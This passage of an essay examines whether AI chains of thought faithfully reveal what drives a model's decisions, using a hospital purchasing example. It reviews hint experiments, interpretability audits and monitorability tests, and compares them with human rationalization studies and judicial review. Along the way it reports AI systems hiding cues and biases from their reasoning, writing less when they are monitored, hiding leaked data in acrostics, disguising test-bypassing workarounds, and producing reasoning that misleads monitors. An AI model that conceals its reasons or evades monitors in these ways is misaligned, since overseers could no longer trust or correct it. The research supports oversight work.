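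Failing to find anything is weak evidence that nothing is there. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When they studied how the model writes rhyming poems, they found it had planned the rhyming word in advance in about half the cases. In the other half, it may not have planned, or their features may have failed to capture the plan. An auditor could similarly miss a computation spread thinly over thousands of features. If an auditor suppresses a factor and the recommendation changes, that is strong evidence that the factor influenced it, but an auditor shouldn't certify the system as unbiased just because a search found nothing.

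Even a complete trace would not show that a decision was right. In one test, Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain in the upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances. The trace showed features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested appetite instead, which fits gallbladder trouble, another of its candidate diagnoses.

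This is reassuring to anyone who knows that visual disturbances are a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, but other readers will see the trace only as a diagram of medical terms. An inspector therefore needs much the same expertise as someone reviewing the written reasons, and must also know how to read the diagram.

### Reading the text and reading the activations

Inspecting the AI can reveal computation that its chain of thought leaves out. If the glove system settles on supplier A while processing the request, before it writes anything, even careful reading won't recover the reason. A model can also do unstated computation while it writes. This may slightly affect the wording, but the activations are more direct evidence of it. Developers can't avoid this by requiring the model to write everything down, because processing the request is itself a computation.

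Commercial incentives are another reason not to depend on the text. Developers adopted chains of thought because they improved models' answers, and their readability was a lucky by-product. If a less readable method worked better, companies would be under pressure to switch.

For now, though, reading the chain of thought takes far less work than inspecting the model, and it helps with what inspectors find hardest, which is forming the right hypothesis. The agents in *AuditBench* often had relevant evidence but could not turn it into the right hypothesis. A line in a chain of thought such as "PM pref = A" gives the auditor a hypothesis, which they can test by suppressing the preference. If the recommendation doesn't change, the line may not have affected it.

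### Which of the courts' worries carry over

Several of the courts' reasons for not questioning officials about their thinking do not apply to software. A hospital does not owe its purchasing system the respect that Frankfurter thought a court owed a Secretary. Inspection also need not disrupt the system's work, since the auditor can examine a copy while the original keeps running.

Scrutiny could discourage candour in AI systems too, although they have no careers to protect. If developers train a model to avoid whatever inspectors detect, it may learn to avoid detection. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models only against confessing in text, yet the tougher version of that training turned tools that read activations from a modest help into a hindrance.

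Cost is also a problem for inspection, because interpretability needs specialists. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, grouped features by hand for each prompt they studied. Caputo hopes that automated audits will let the cost of oversight grow more slowly than the complexity of the systems, and he accepts that his proposal fails if they don't. He also expects vendors to resist inspection by claiming that their models are trade secrets. Courts already handle such claims by letting a party's experts see confidential material under a protective order, and he would do the same for AI models. He thinks a system that is too secret for anyone to evaluate should not make decisions that affect people's rights.

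Inspection can also intrude on people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions of activations revealed traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, which the model could infer from context. An auditor who inspects a hospital's AI system might therefore learn things about patients that they never disclosed and that aren't in any document. Legal protections for confidential records would need to cover a model's inferences as well as the text people enter.

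Justice Thomas's worry about endless searches for hidden motives becomes stronger, because in a model with millions of features a challenger would nearly always find something suspicious. Suppose an auditor watches 100 features that vary independently and flags a decision whenever any of them is in its own top 1%. The auditor would flag about 63% of decisions even if nothing were wrong (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). An overseer would have to specify in advance which factors are improper and how much influence is too much. For example, the hospital could reject a recommendation if suppressing the manager's preference reverses the recommendation in more than one in twenty reruns.

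## Does the written reasoning show what produced the answer?

If the chain of thought always named what decided the recommendation, the hospital would have much less reason to study its system's activations. How often it does so is the first factual question on which the two positions differ. A low rate is acceptable to someone who wants only an adequate justification, as Hadfield does in most cases, but not to an overseer who reads the text to find out why the system chose supplier A.

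### The hint experiment

It is hard to check whether a chain of thought contains the operative reason when nobody knows what that reason was, so researchers plant one. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to one option, such as a remark that the answer is C. They count how often the model's reasoning mentions the cue in the cases where it switches to that option. Suppose the cue changes the model's answer to 200 questions out of 1,000, and the reasoning mentions the cue in 50 of those 200. The admission rate is then 25%. Researchers exclude the other 800 questions because the cue did not change the model's answers to them.

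In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sample multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always in the same place, say B. The models then often chose B for the real question too, even when it was wrong. As Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, the models wrote detailed arguments for these wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

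In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a version of this experiment on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. According to Barez and colleagues, the reasoning mentioned the planted answer about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

Some switches happen by chance. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, allow for this with a formula that epidemiologists also use. If a model picks C in a share p₀ of runs without the cue and p₁ with it, then the cue must have influenced at least this share of the C answers in the second group:

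R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

A model that picks C 20% of the time without the cue and 80% with it has an R of 75%. If its reasoning mentions the cue in only 30% of those C answers, it discloses at most 40% of the influence (0.30 / 0.75). The formula can't identify which answers the cue influenced, so the hospital could use it to estimate how often its system's reasoning discloses the purchasing manager's influence, but not to determine whether the manager's taste decided last Tuesday's order.

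### Influences that nobody planted

A hint that the answer is C looks odd in a question, and newer models are less easily swayed by it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests therefore lose value as models improve. If a strong model rarely changes its answer to match the hint, researchers have few cases to study and learn little about its reasoning. Tests that look for mistakes in the reasoning lose value in the same way. Anthropic conceded in its model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable test dedicated to faithfulness.

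Other researchers have looked for existing influences on models' answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined 15 frontier models and found that some leaned towards particular answers depending on the question's template, then wrote reasoning to support them. The paper presents several lines of evidence that point to rationalization rather than the models recalling different facts on different occasions.

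The larger study, by Arcuschin and colleagues, covers hiring, loans and admissions. In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured women without citing sex as a reason. Most of the effects in hiring were between 3 and 5 percentage points. Across all three tasks, nearly every model had some hidden preference, and those concerning sex or race favoured women or minorities.

Models did cite many other factors that changed their decisions, such as how close a job applicant lived. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed the most of the seven models, mentioning one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But a model can mention a factor and still misstate its effect. In loan decisions, Grok's reasoning would note an applicant's background and call it irrelevant to the finances. An auditor who read that would still know to test whether the applicant's background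 affected the decision.

Arcuschin and colleagues also checked their method by instructing a model to be biased, either secretly or openly. The method detected 85% of the secret biases and never flagged an open one as secret, so their counts of hidden biases are probably too low. Training a model to reason did not obviously reduce hidden biases. On the loan task, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had as many as a comparable model without that training.

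The gap persists in later models. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested four, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that some edits to a scenario substantially changed their decisions without showing up in their explanations. The paper does not conclude that models are blind to changes in the prose, because changes to numbers are easier to name. In the first stage, between 92% and 100% of the rationales carried the same label, "expected value", which gives a reviewer very little help in working out which decisions would change if the facts did.

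*Would this change your answer?* (2026) used an automated search to find many more kinds of unfaithful reasoning than hint tests do, including cases where the text contained no false claim but omitted an important part of the decision. It also tested interpretability tools on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its reasoning switched on. The tools gave no improvement over the transcript alone, plausibly because the written reasoning had already helped the reader.

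### Predicting a model from its explanations

An explanation can leave things out and still be useful. Mayne and colleagues measured that usefulness by asking whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same real dataset, differing in at most two features, such as the patient's age.
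3. A second model predicts the first model's answer to the new case, once without seeing the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

They then calculate how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the second model is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. A score of 100% would mean that explanations made the predictions perfect, and a negative score would mean that they made them less accurate.

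Across 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. The results were similar when the predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation for the user. None of the models could have scored 100%, because they don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, which scored about 36%, the researchers estimated that the highest possible score was about 78%.

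Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, and most on predicting diabetes, at 43%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle continue and kill four men or making it swerve and kill four women. It let the vehicle continue, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Anyone who had believed the explanation would have predicted that it would let the vehicle continue again. For the models reported in detail, about 6% to 15% of explanations misled all five predictors, with the highest rates in the smallest models.

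To test whether any plausible explanation would have helped as much, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain consistently fell, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they take as evidence that models know something about their own decisions that outsiders do not. But an outsider's explanation still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what the predictors learned was how a sensible model might think about the case. An overseer looking for an improper reason needs the remaining part, which only the model itself could supply.

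Mayne and colleagues found that when models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their sex or race did not. They suggest that models mostly have trouble describing how they use relevant facts, rather than covering up social bias. This is more consistent with Arcuschin and colleagues' results than it seems. A hidden preference that shifts approvals by three percentage points changes too few decisions to have much effect on how well anyone could predict them, but it would matter a good deal across thousands of loans.

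None of these tests measures faithfulness itself. A hint test measures whether the text discloses one known cue. The prediction test measures whether the text is informative, and an account can be informative while describing the wrong process. For instance, anyone could predict Claude's correct sums from its schoolbook account of how it adds two numbers. Hospital staff who want to know what would change the system's advice should care most about prediction, but an auditor looking for the manager's influence should care about disclosure, which can't be inferred from a good prediction score. Mayne and colleagues add that their score is an average over cases where models had no clear incentive to mislead, and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

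### When the model needs the text

Most hint experiments make written reasoning look bad because the model can usually choose an option without writing anything, so the text may be an afterthought. In another 2025 paper, Emmons and colleagues distinguished this kind of text, which rationalizes an answer the model has already computed, from text the model uses to compute the answer. They argued that a monitor can rely on the text when the model couldn't do the task without it, since the text then serves as the model's memory. According to Bürger and colleagues, monitors performed perfectly or almost perfectly in the few earlier experiments that clearly met this condition.

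Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested how far models depend on what they write, using a puzzle in which every step has one right answer. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model has to write down the full arrangement after each of a series of swaps. Suppose the boxes start as A B C D and the first swap is between boxes 1 and 2, so the model writes B A C D. Xin changes that line to a wrong arrangement, such as C A B D, and lets the model continue. If the next swap is between boxes 3 and 4, a model that relies on the text will write C A D B. A model that has kept track of the letters internally could ignore the altered line and write B A D C.

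Xin ran the test on 25 open models. The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), followed the altered line to the final answer 16% to 18% of the time, compared with 97% to 100% for the 14-billion-parameter models. Two other families of models showed the same rise. Some of the rise reflects competence, because a model that can't track the letters can't carry an error forward correctly. But larger models still relied more on the text when Xin counted only puzzles on which the model had been right up to the altered line. Without written steps, every capable model could only guess once a puzzle had four or more swaps.

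This is good evidence that reading the reasoning is worthwhile, but it comes from one artificial puzzle and from models far smaller than the leading ones. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depended less on their chains of thought on many ordinary tasks. Both findings can be right, because a larger model can answer more ordinary questions without writing out steps but still has to write them down when a puzzle needs more steps than it can do internally. Xin also points out that depending on written steps is different from disclosing a cue. A model could need every line of its working and still not mention the remark that the answer is C.

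Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion by altering activations. They gave a model a prompt that included written reasoning, then replaced the activations at the words of the reasoning with activations from a prompt without it. They measured how much this reduced the model's probability of giving a fixed reference answer, and compared the drop with the effect of replacing activations elsewhere in the prompt. A score of 0 means the answer showed no special dependence on the reasoning, and 1 means it depended on the reasoning alone. Four of the eight prompts in their main table scored 0, and the highest score was 0.56, on a logic problem that the model got wrong.

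They call this causal bypass, meaning that the model reaches its answer without relying on the text, and conclude that chains of thought are often decorative. But their main model had only 0.5 billion parameters. Xin's models of about that size also seldom followed their own steps, so a low score is roughly what one would expect and doesn't show that larger models behave the same way.

Sceptics also have evidence from bigger models, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes some of it. In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found that between 30% and 60% of the steps that leading open models wrote on mathematics problems had minimal effect on the answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares a chain of thought to mumbling to jog one's memory, in which the words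 barely matter. When his lab replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text in one study, the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses some well-known negative results from Apple as the product of a training quirk in now-obsolete models. He may be right, but Apple's researchers were asking whether models could solve hard problems reliably. Kambhampati accepts that models can produce impressive results, and doubts only that the text describes how. Steps that don't affect the answer are also weaker evidence than they seem, because even if they make up half of a chain of thought, the real reason may still be in the other half, though harder for a reader to find.

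Bürger and colleagues found that a factor can influence a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning, even when the model can't reach the answer without writing. This is because the model may need to write out other parts of the task but not that one. The glove system might need to write down its sums to compare two complicated quotes, but it would not need to write anything down to favour the supplier that the manager likes.

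### GPT-6 Astra writes less

The argument from necessity also protects less as models learn to do more without writing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, includes a measurement by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute gave Astra competition mathematics problems and made it answer without a chain of thought. It expressed the result as a time horizon, the length of problem on which the model succeeds half the time. Astra's was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. (The figure may be too high if Astra had come across some of the problems in training.)

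OpenAI also tested how well a monitor could work out what Astra had done. The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, and in one group of tests OpenAI did nothing to encourage Astra to evade it. These tests were of three types:

- Intervention: OpenAI changes something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process: OpenAI sets a task with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps Astra took.
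- Outcome property: OpenAI measures some feature of the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

In each type, the monitor saw the task along with the chain of thought alone, the actions and final outputs alone, or everything.

When given only the chain of thought, the monitor generally did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra's chains of thought were shorter and sometimes empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length. The problem therefore seems to be more missing reasoning than false reasoning, but an auditor still can't review reasoning that wasn't written down.

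The difference persisted in a set of health queries labelled "Patient Opinion", where OpenAI's change to the input shifted Astra's answers overall, but the chain of thought gave a rationale that seemed independent of the change. This is another example of the hard cell of the table, in one of the most capable models of 2026. In tests where coding tasks were impossible to complete honestly, the problem was more one of tone. Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code modularization, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more explicit that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment.

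Astra's actions and final outputs, however, became easier to monitor on their own. On the same health queries, its final answers acknowledged the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, which OpenAI counts as a clear improvement. Betley and colleagues had found final answers less candid than the reasoning before them, but given Astra's results, an auditor can't assume that the reasoning will always be more honest.

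In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra both leaked confidential figures while preparing a conference recap. Sol hid them in acrostics and image metadata, while Astra usually put them in encoded comments that were easy to spot. OpenAI notes that this part of Astra's improvement came from being worse at hiding the leak, not from being less inclined to hide it.

Even when the monitor saw everything, Astra was generally harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Watching actions can't fully make up for the loss, because many actions don't reveal the reasons behind them. OpenAI expects that a highly destructive act would usually be recognizable from the act alone, but says deliberate underperformance can look just like a lack of ability.

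Astra could also shape its reasoning on request far better than earlier models. In chains of thought of around 1,000 tokens, it followed instructions about how to write them 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, when OpenAI instructed it to attack a decoy system and told it that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, Astra wrote much less, although nobody had asked it to hide anything. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. A fall in monitorability therefore need not mean that a model behaves worse, but it does leave the overseer with less evidence of how the model behaves.

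### What a clean chain of thought is worth

A calculation shows how much a chain of thought that mentions nothing improper should reassure an auditor. Suppose the manager's preference affects 10% of the hospital's decisions and is given as a reason in the chain of thought for 25% of those. Suppose also that it is never given as a reason for a decision it didn't affect.

Out of 1,000 decisions, the preference then affects 100. The chain of thought mentions the preference in 25 of these and omits it in 75. Adding the 900 unaffected decisions, the auditor sees 975 clean chains of thought, meaning ones that don't mention the preference. Reading a clean one lowers the chance that the preference affected the decision from 10% to 7.7% (75 in 975). If the chain of thought mentioned the preference in 90% of affected decisions, the chance would fall to 1.1% (10 in 910).

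For any starting probability p and admission rate a, the formula is:

P(factor operated, given a clean text) = p(1 − a) / (1 − pa)

False admissions would mainly make the texts that admit the preference less reliable. If the system wrongly gave the preference as a reason in 5% of the 900 unaffected decisions, 45 of the 70 admissions would be false. Among decisions with clean texts, the share affected by the preference would rise only from 7.7% to 8.1%.

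The result depends heavily on the admission rate, which varies by model and factor. The 25% comes from hints given to a model from early 2025. Arcuschin and colleagues found a rate of 12.4% for religion in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, which would leave the probability at 8.9%. Training can raise the rate. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example of a model that, after training, stated that it was deferring to the user's opinion. The hospital would do best to measure its own rate by running the hint experiment on past orders, with the manager's sentence as the hint.

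A low admission rate matters much less when the auditor reads many decisions. With the original figures, any one chain of thought has a 2.5% chance of containing an admission (10% × 25%). An auditor who reads 200 of them has about a 99% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.975²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99), and needs only one to know what to test for. This assumes the admissions are independent of one another. If the system has learned never to mention the manager, reading more of its reasoning won't help.

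## Can a reviewer tell good reasoning from rationalization?

Even if a chain of thought contains no admission that its reasons were invented, an auditor can find bad arguments by reading carefully, such as a claim in a memo that supplier A is faster when the quotes show that A is slower. A bad argument may be a sign of rationalization, since invented reasons might be weaker than real ones. But a good argument may also have played no part in the decision, and an auditor needs outside evidence to show that, such as an email or a rerun with one detail changed.

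### Stockings and photographs

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly.

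In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then answered questions such as naming a detergent. The word pairs doubled the frequency of the answers they hinted at, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the words had probably affected them, but these reports were a poor guide to the words' actual influence. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for one, the number of students who reported an influence was more than twice the number probably influenced.

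Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong about themselves. Their results therefore show that sincere explanations can be false, but not how often they are. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found much better self-knowledge when people chose between options with several attributes. The weights people reported giving each attribute correlated well with the weights their choices implied, averaging 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half of participants also identified exactly how they had combined the attributes, two to three times as many as guessing would produce.

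The two sets of results are compatible. A shopper can know that she cares more about price than colour and still not notice that she favours whichever item is on the right. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a philosophical objection to the usual reading of the stocking study, arguing that researchers tested whether people knew what had caused their decision process, when introspection is about the process itself. That may defend introspection, but it doesn't help an auditor, who wants to know the causes.

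Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to elicit individual explanations that were false. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at the time in only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. Including later reports raised the figure to no more than 26%. Participants were no more likely to notice a swap when the two women looked very different.

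Most participants then explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the woman in the swapped photograph had. Three raters scored all the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which followed a swap, and the scores did not differ between swapped and unswapped choices. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those explanations, so a reader could not use this as a test. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea, and shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the experimenters exchanged cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit, shoppers noticed no more than half the time.

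Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews afterwards confirmed the participants had not simply been afraid to speak up. Their explanations therefore differ from a pretext like the one in the census case, where the policy director knew he was looking for a rationale and his emails were evidence of it. A shopper who sincerely believes that the right-hand stockings are better has no hidden motive to admit under oath, and no colleague could report one. The experimenters could expose the error only because they controlled the situation and knew, for example, that the stockings were identical. Even then, the stocking study found a pattern across 52 people but did not show whose choices position had influenced.

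### Reasoning that misleads its reader

An explanation can also make a reviewer worse at spotting a plain violation. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that score well. In one setting, they rewarded it for recommending a small payoff now over a larger one later. They then gave it written principles that required the opposite and tracked its reasoning over ten rounds of training.

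The model broke the principles more and more often, and wrote increasingly strained arguments that it was following them. In one case, the principles called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate payoff, arguing in part that the user might not need the larger one in a year. Another version, which Howe and Carroll had rewarded for complying with harmful requests, argued that a racist essay would anger people and so help combat racism.

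Motivated reasoning is reasoning that works towards a conclusion the reasoner already wants. A chain of thought could record such reasoning faithfully and still mislead the reader.

To measure that danger, Howe and Carroll used the model from before the training as a monitor. It judged whether each answer followed the principles, once with the reasoning and once without. They counted the cases where the monitor caught a violation from the answer alone but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. The count rose during training in all five settings, although the training did not reward the model for fooling a monitor.

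A stronger monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was misled by the reasoning in at most two of 60 cases, so the danger is greatest when the monitor is weak. The experiment also made rationalization likely, because all the training pushed in one direction and the instructions had the model say what it thought was right before working through the principles. When Howe and Carroll told it to follow the principles instead, it complied more, though in most settings its compliance still fell as training continued.

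Howe and Carroll point out that developers often use small monitors because they are faster and cost less to run. Passing difficult cases to a larger model doesn't solve the problem, because a small monitor is unlikely to pass on a case if the argument has persuaded it to approve. Developers could run the small monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and send the larger model every case where the two verdicts differ. This would not help in the gloves example, where either supplier is a defensible choice and the answer alone doesn't violate anything.

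### A jury with the reference answers

The jury in Li and colleagues' security study did badly even though it had the reference answers. On the set of analyses where it scored 42%, it was too harsh in 20 of 59 cases and too lenient in 14. It also seldom recognized an incorrect analysis. Of the 34 analyses from three models that human reviewers judged incorrect, the jury labelled only four incorrect, 27 partially correct and three fully correct.

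According to one analysis, null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text in the C programming language, would make a program reserve too little memory and overflow it. The jury unanimously accepted this. Two human experts rejected it because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. The explanation sounded plausible, and a reader needed to know how those functions work to see that it was wrong.

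Li and colleagues tried a stricter version, in which the jury had to quote code as evidence for each condition of a vulnerability. The jury then labelled almost nothing as correct. The stricter instructions changed which mistakes the jury made but did not fix its judgment.

The 42% probably understates how well such a jury would do on everyday work, because Li and colleagues deliberately overrepresented cases that their monitor got wrong. The task was also hard for people. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two experts' agreement with each other was 0.56, and the jury's agreement with each expert was about 0.15. Newer models have since overtaken the OpenAI models used as jurors, and Li and colleagues expect better models to make better monitors.

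In their second study, they gave a model multiple-choice questions with a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong option. A monitor then had to pick out the cases where the note had changed the answer, and it got all 22 right. But the monitor also had the answer key. The model gave the professor's wrong answer in every case where the note had worked and the right answer in every other case, so the monitor could have got the same score by checking the answers and ignoring the reasoning. The hospital's auditor couldn't do this, because the hospital has no answer key for gloves.

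Li and colleagues also looked for where in the network the note had its effect. In the run with the note, they swapped in activations from the run without it and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer recovered. One search found promising sites, but the effect did not hold up in follow-up tests, and none of the seven analyses isolated a compact mechanism. The influence may be spread across the network, or the methods may have missed it. A monitor can therefore detect an influence that nobody can yet locate inside the model, though here it detected the influence from the model's answers.

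### Right answers with flawed steps

Knowing the right answer can even make flawed reasoning harder to spot. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning but left the answer unchanged. They shuffled the steps, deleted an essential one, removed a fact from the question, or replaced the argument with a circular one. Nine models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw.

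The models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also graded well when the answer and the reasoning were both right or both wrong. When the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed, OpenAI's o1 caught only 25.2% of the flaws, GPT-5 caught 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, caught 83.4%.

Models often solved the problem themselves and then checked whether the answers matched. Some noticed an odd step and made up a justification for it. In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The damaged solution cites the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" as the reason there are 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting it with an equation it did not contain. The grade has some basis, because the solution does state that 20 and its double add up to 60, but it never derives the 20. Some of the models' errors may come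 from giving credit to arguments that a competent reader could repair.

Sun and colleagues tested the cause on four open models, using solutions the models had wrongly approved. They replaced the activations at the final answer with those from a copy of the solution whose answer was off by one. The steps stayed the same, but between 52% and 86% of the verdicts flipped to rejection. A wrong answer is itself a reason to reject a solution, so a flip doesn't prove the model had found the flaw. But the models' written evaluations also identified flawed steps much more often after the change.

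People did fairly well on the same kind of test. Sun and colleagues recruited 195 American adults, who solved 80.8% of the problems and caught 74.5% of the flaws in reasoning that reached the right answer. Most of the models did worse, but they were also tested on harder problems, while the people were given only grade-school ones. When the flaw was a missing step, people were close to chance too.

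A reviewer who already thinks A is the right supplier may therefore be badly placed to notice that the memo's argument for A doesn't work. Howe and Carroll's results suggest judging a conclusion before reading the reasons for it, whereas these results suggest judging the reasons without knowing the conclusion. The hospital could do both by using two reviewers. One would see the quotes without the memo, and the other would see the memo with the suppliers' names and the recommendation blacked out. (This extrapolates from the two experiments, and neither tested it.)

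### Judges and the conclusions they like

Federal judges have long experience of reviewing reasons, and they must defend their rulings in writing. Miles and Sunstein (2008), in *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, examined whether judges apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test evenly. *Depoliticizing Administrative Law* (Sunstein and Miles, 2008) describes the method. The researchers collected appeals-court decisions from 1996 to 2006 that reviewed the Environmental Protection Agency or the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which settles disputes between employers and unions. They classed an agency's decision as liberal if a company challenged it and conservative if an environmental group or a union did. They also read the cases and corrected the label where this rule got it wrong.

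Judges appointed by Democratic presidents were far more likely to vote against conservative decisions as arbitrary than against liberal ones. Republican appointees did the reverse. The pattern was strongest when all three judges on a panel had been appointed by presidents of the same party.

As Sunstein and Miles argue, Republican and Democratic appointees can't both be correcting the same skew in agency decisions, because they vote in opposite directions. If agencies make more mistakes in one political direction, even a neutral judge would strike down more decisions of that kind, but this defence could explain the votes of only one group.

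Miles and Sunstein doubt that hard look review works as a neutral safeguard and suggest that courts might soften it, though they do not claim that politics dominates judges' votes. Strauss (2008), in *Overseers or "The Deciders"*, replied that legal realists had long taught lawyers to suspect that judges' political outlook explains much of how they rule. The divide has lasted in rulings since March 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Growing Judicial Polarization Complicates NLRB's Court Tests*. The NLRB won 70% of its cases before panels with a Republican-appointed majority and 81% before panels with a Democratic-appointed one. Those figures cover every ground of review, not only arbitrariness.

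These studies measure whether judges agree that an agency's reasons are good enough, not how well judges detect a hidden motive. The justices in the census case also split by party on whether Ross's reasons were adequate, with all five Republican appointees finding that they were and all four Democratic appointees finding that they weren't. Judges have no answer key, but their views about which policies are right may affect how they read an argument, much as a correct answer affected the models.

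An overseer of AI can test for this more easily than a court can. The hospital could write two memos with equally strong arguments, one for each supplier, and see whether its reviewers more often approve the memo for the supplier they prefer.

### The errors that survive review

Reviewers' blind spots matter more once an AI system has learned from their verdicts. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, about plans to have AI agents do the research that would show whether the next generation of AI is safe. They argue that even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything, training them on human approval will tend to leave the errors that people are least likely to catch.

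Filtering alone has some of this effect. Suppose 100 memos each contain one error, 80 of them obvious and 20 subtle, and a reviewer catches 95% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. The first review catches 80 errors and leaves 20, of which 16 are subtle. A second reviewer with the same abilities would catch only about seven of those 20, or 35%, compared with 80% in the first review.

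Training adds to the problem. A system that learns from reviewers' verdicts loses reward only for the errors they notice, so it learns to stop making those errors but not the ones they miss, even if it has no intent to deceive.

Bowkis and colleagues expect some AI errors to be hard to catch because people wouldn't make them. For example, an agent might name the file for a test of hidden scheming "scheming_test.py" and so tip off the model being tested. They also warn against counting papers, because ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe may together provide little more evidence than one if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption. They argue for where errors will collect rather than measuring it, and they accept that many errors in current AI research are fairly easy to catch.

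One reply is to have someone who wants to find flaws look for them. In debate, a proposed method of oversight, two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a judge only has to settle a point that decides the dispute. Other methods split a hard question into easier ones or send the work to adversarial reviewers. An opponent looks for the most damaging flaw even when the argument seems sound enough that an ordinary reviewer might stop. A specialist can also know things a generalist doesn't, as the human experts did about null characters.

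Extra reviewers help only if they miss different things. If three reviewers each independently miss a flaw 60% of the time, all three will miss it about 22% of the time (0.6³ ≈ 0.22). If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three will still miss it 60% of the time.

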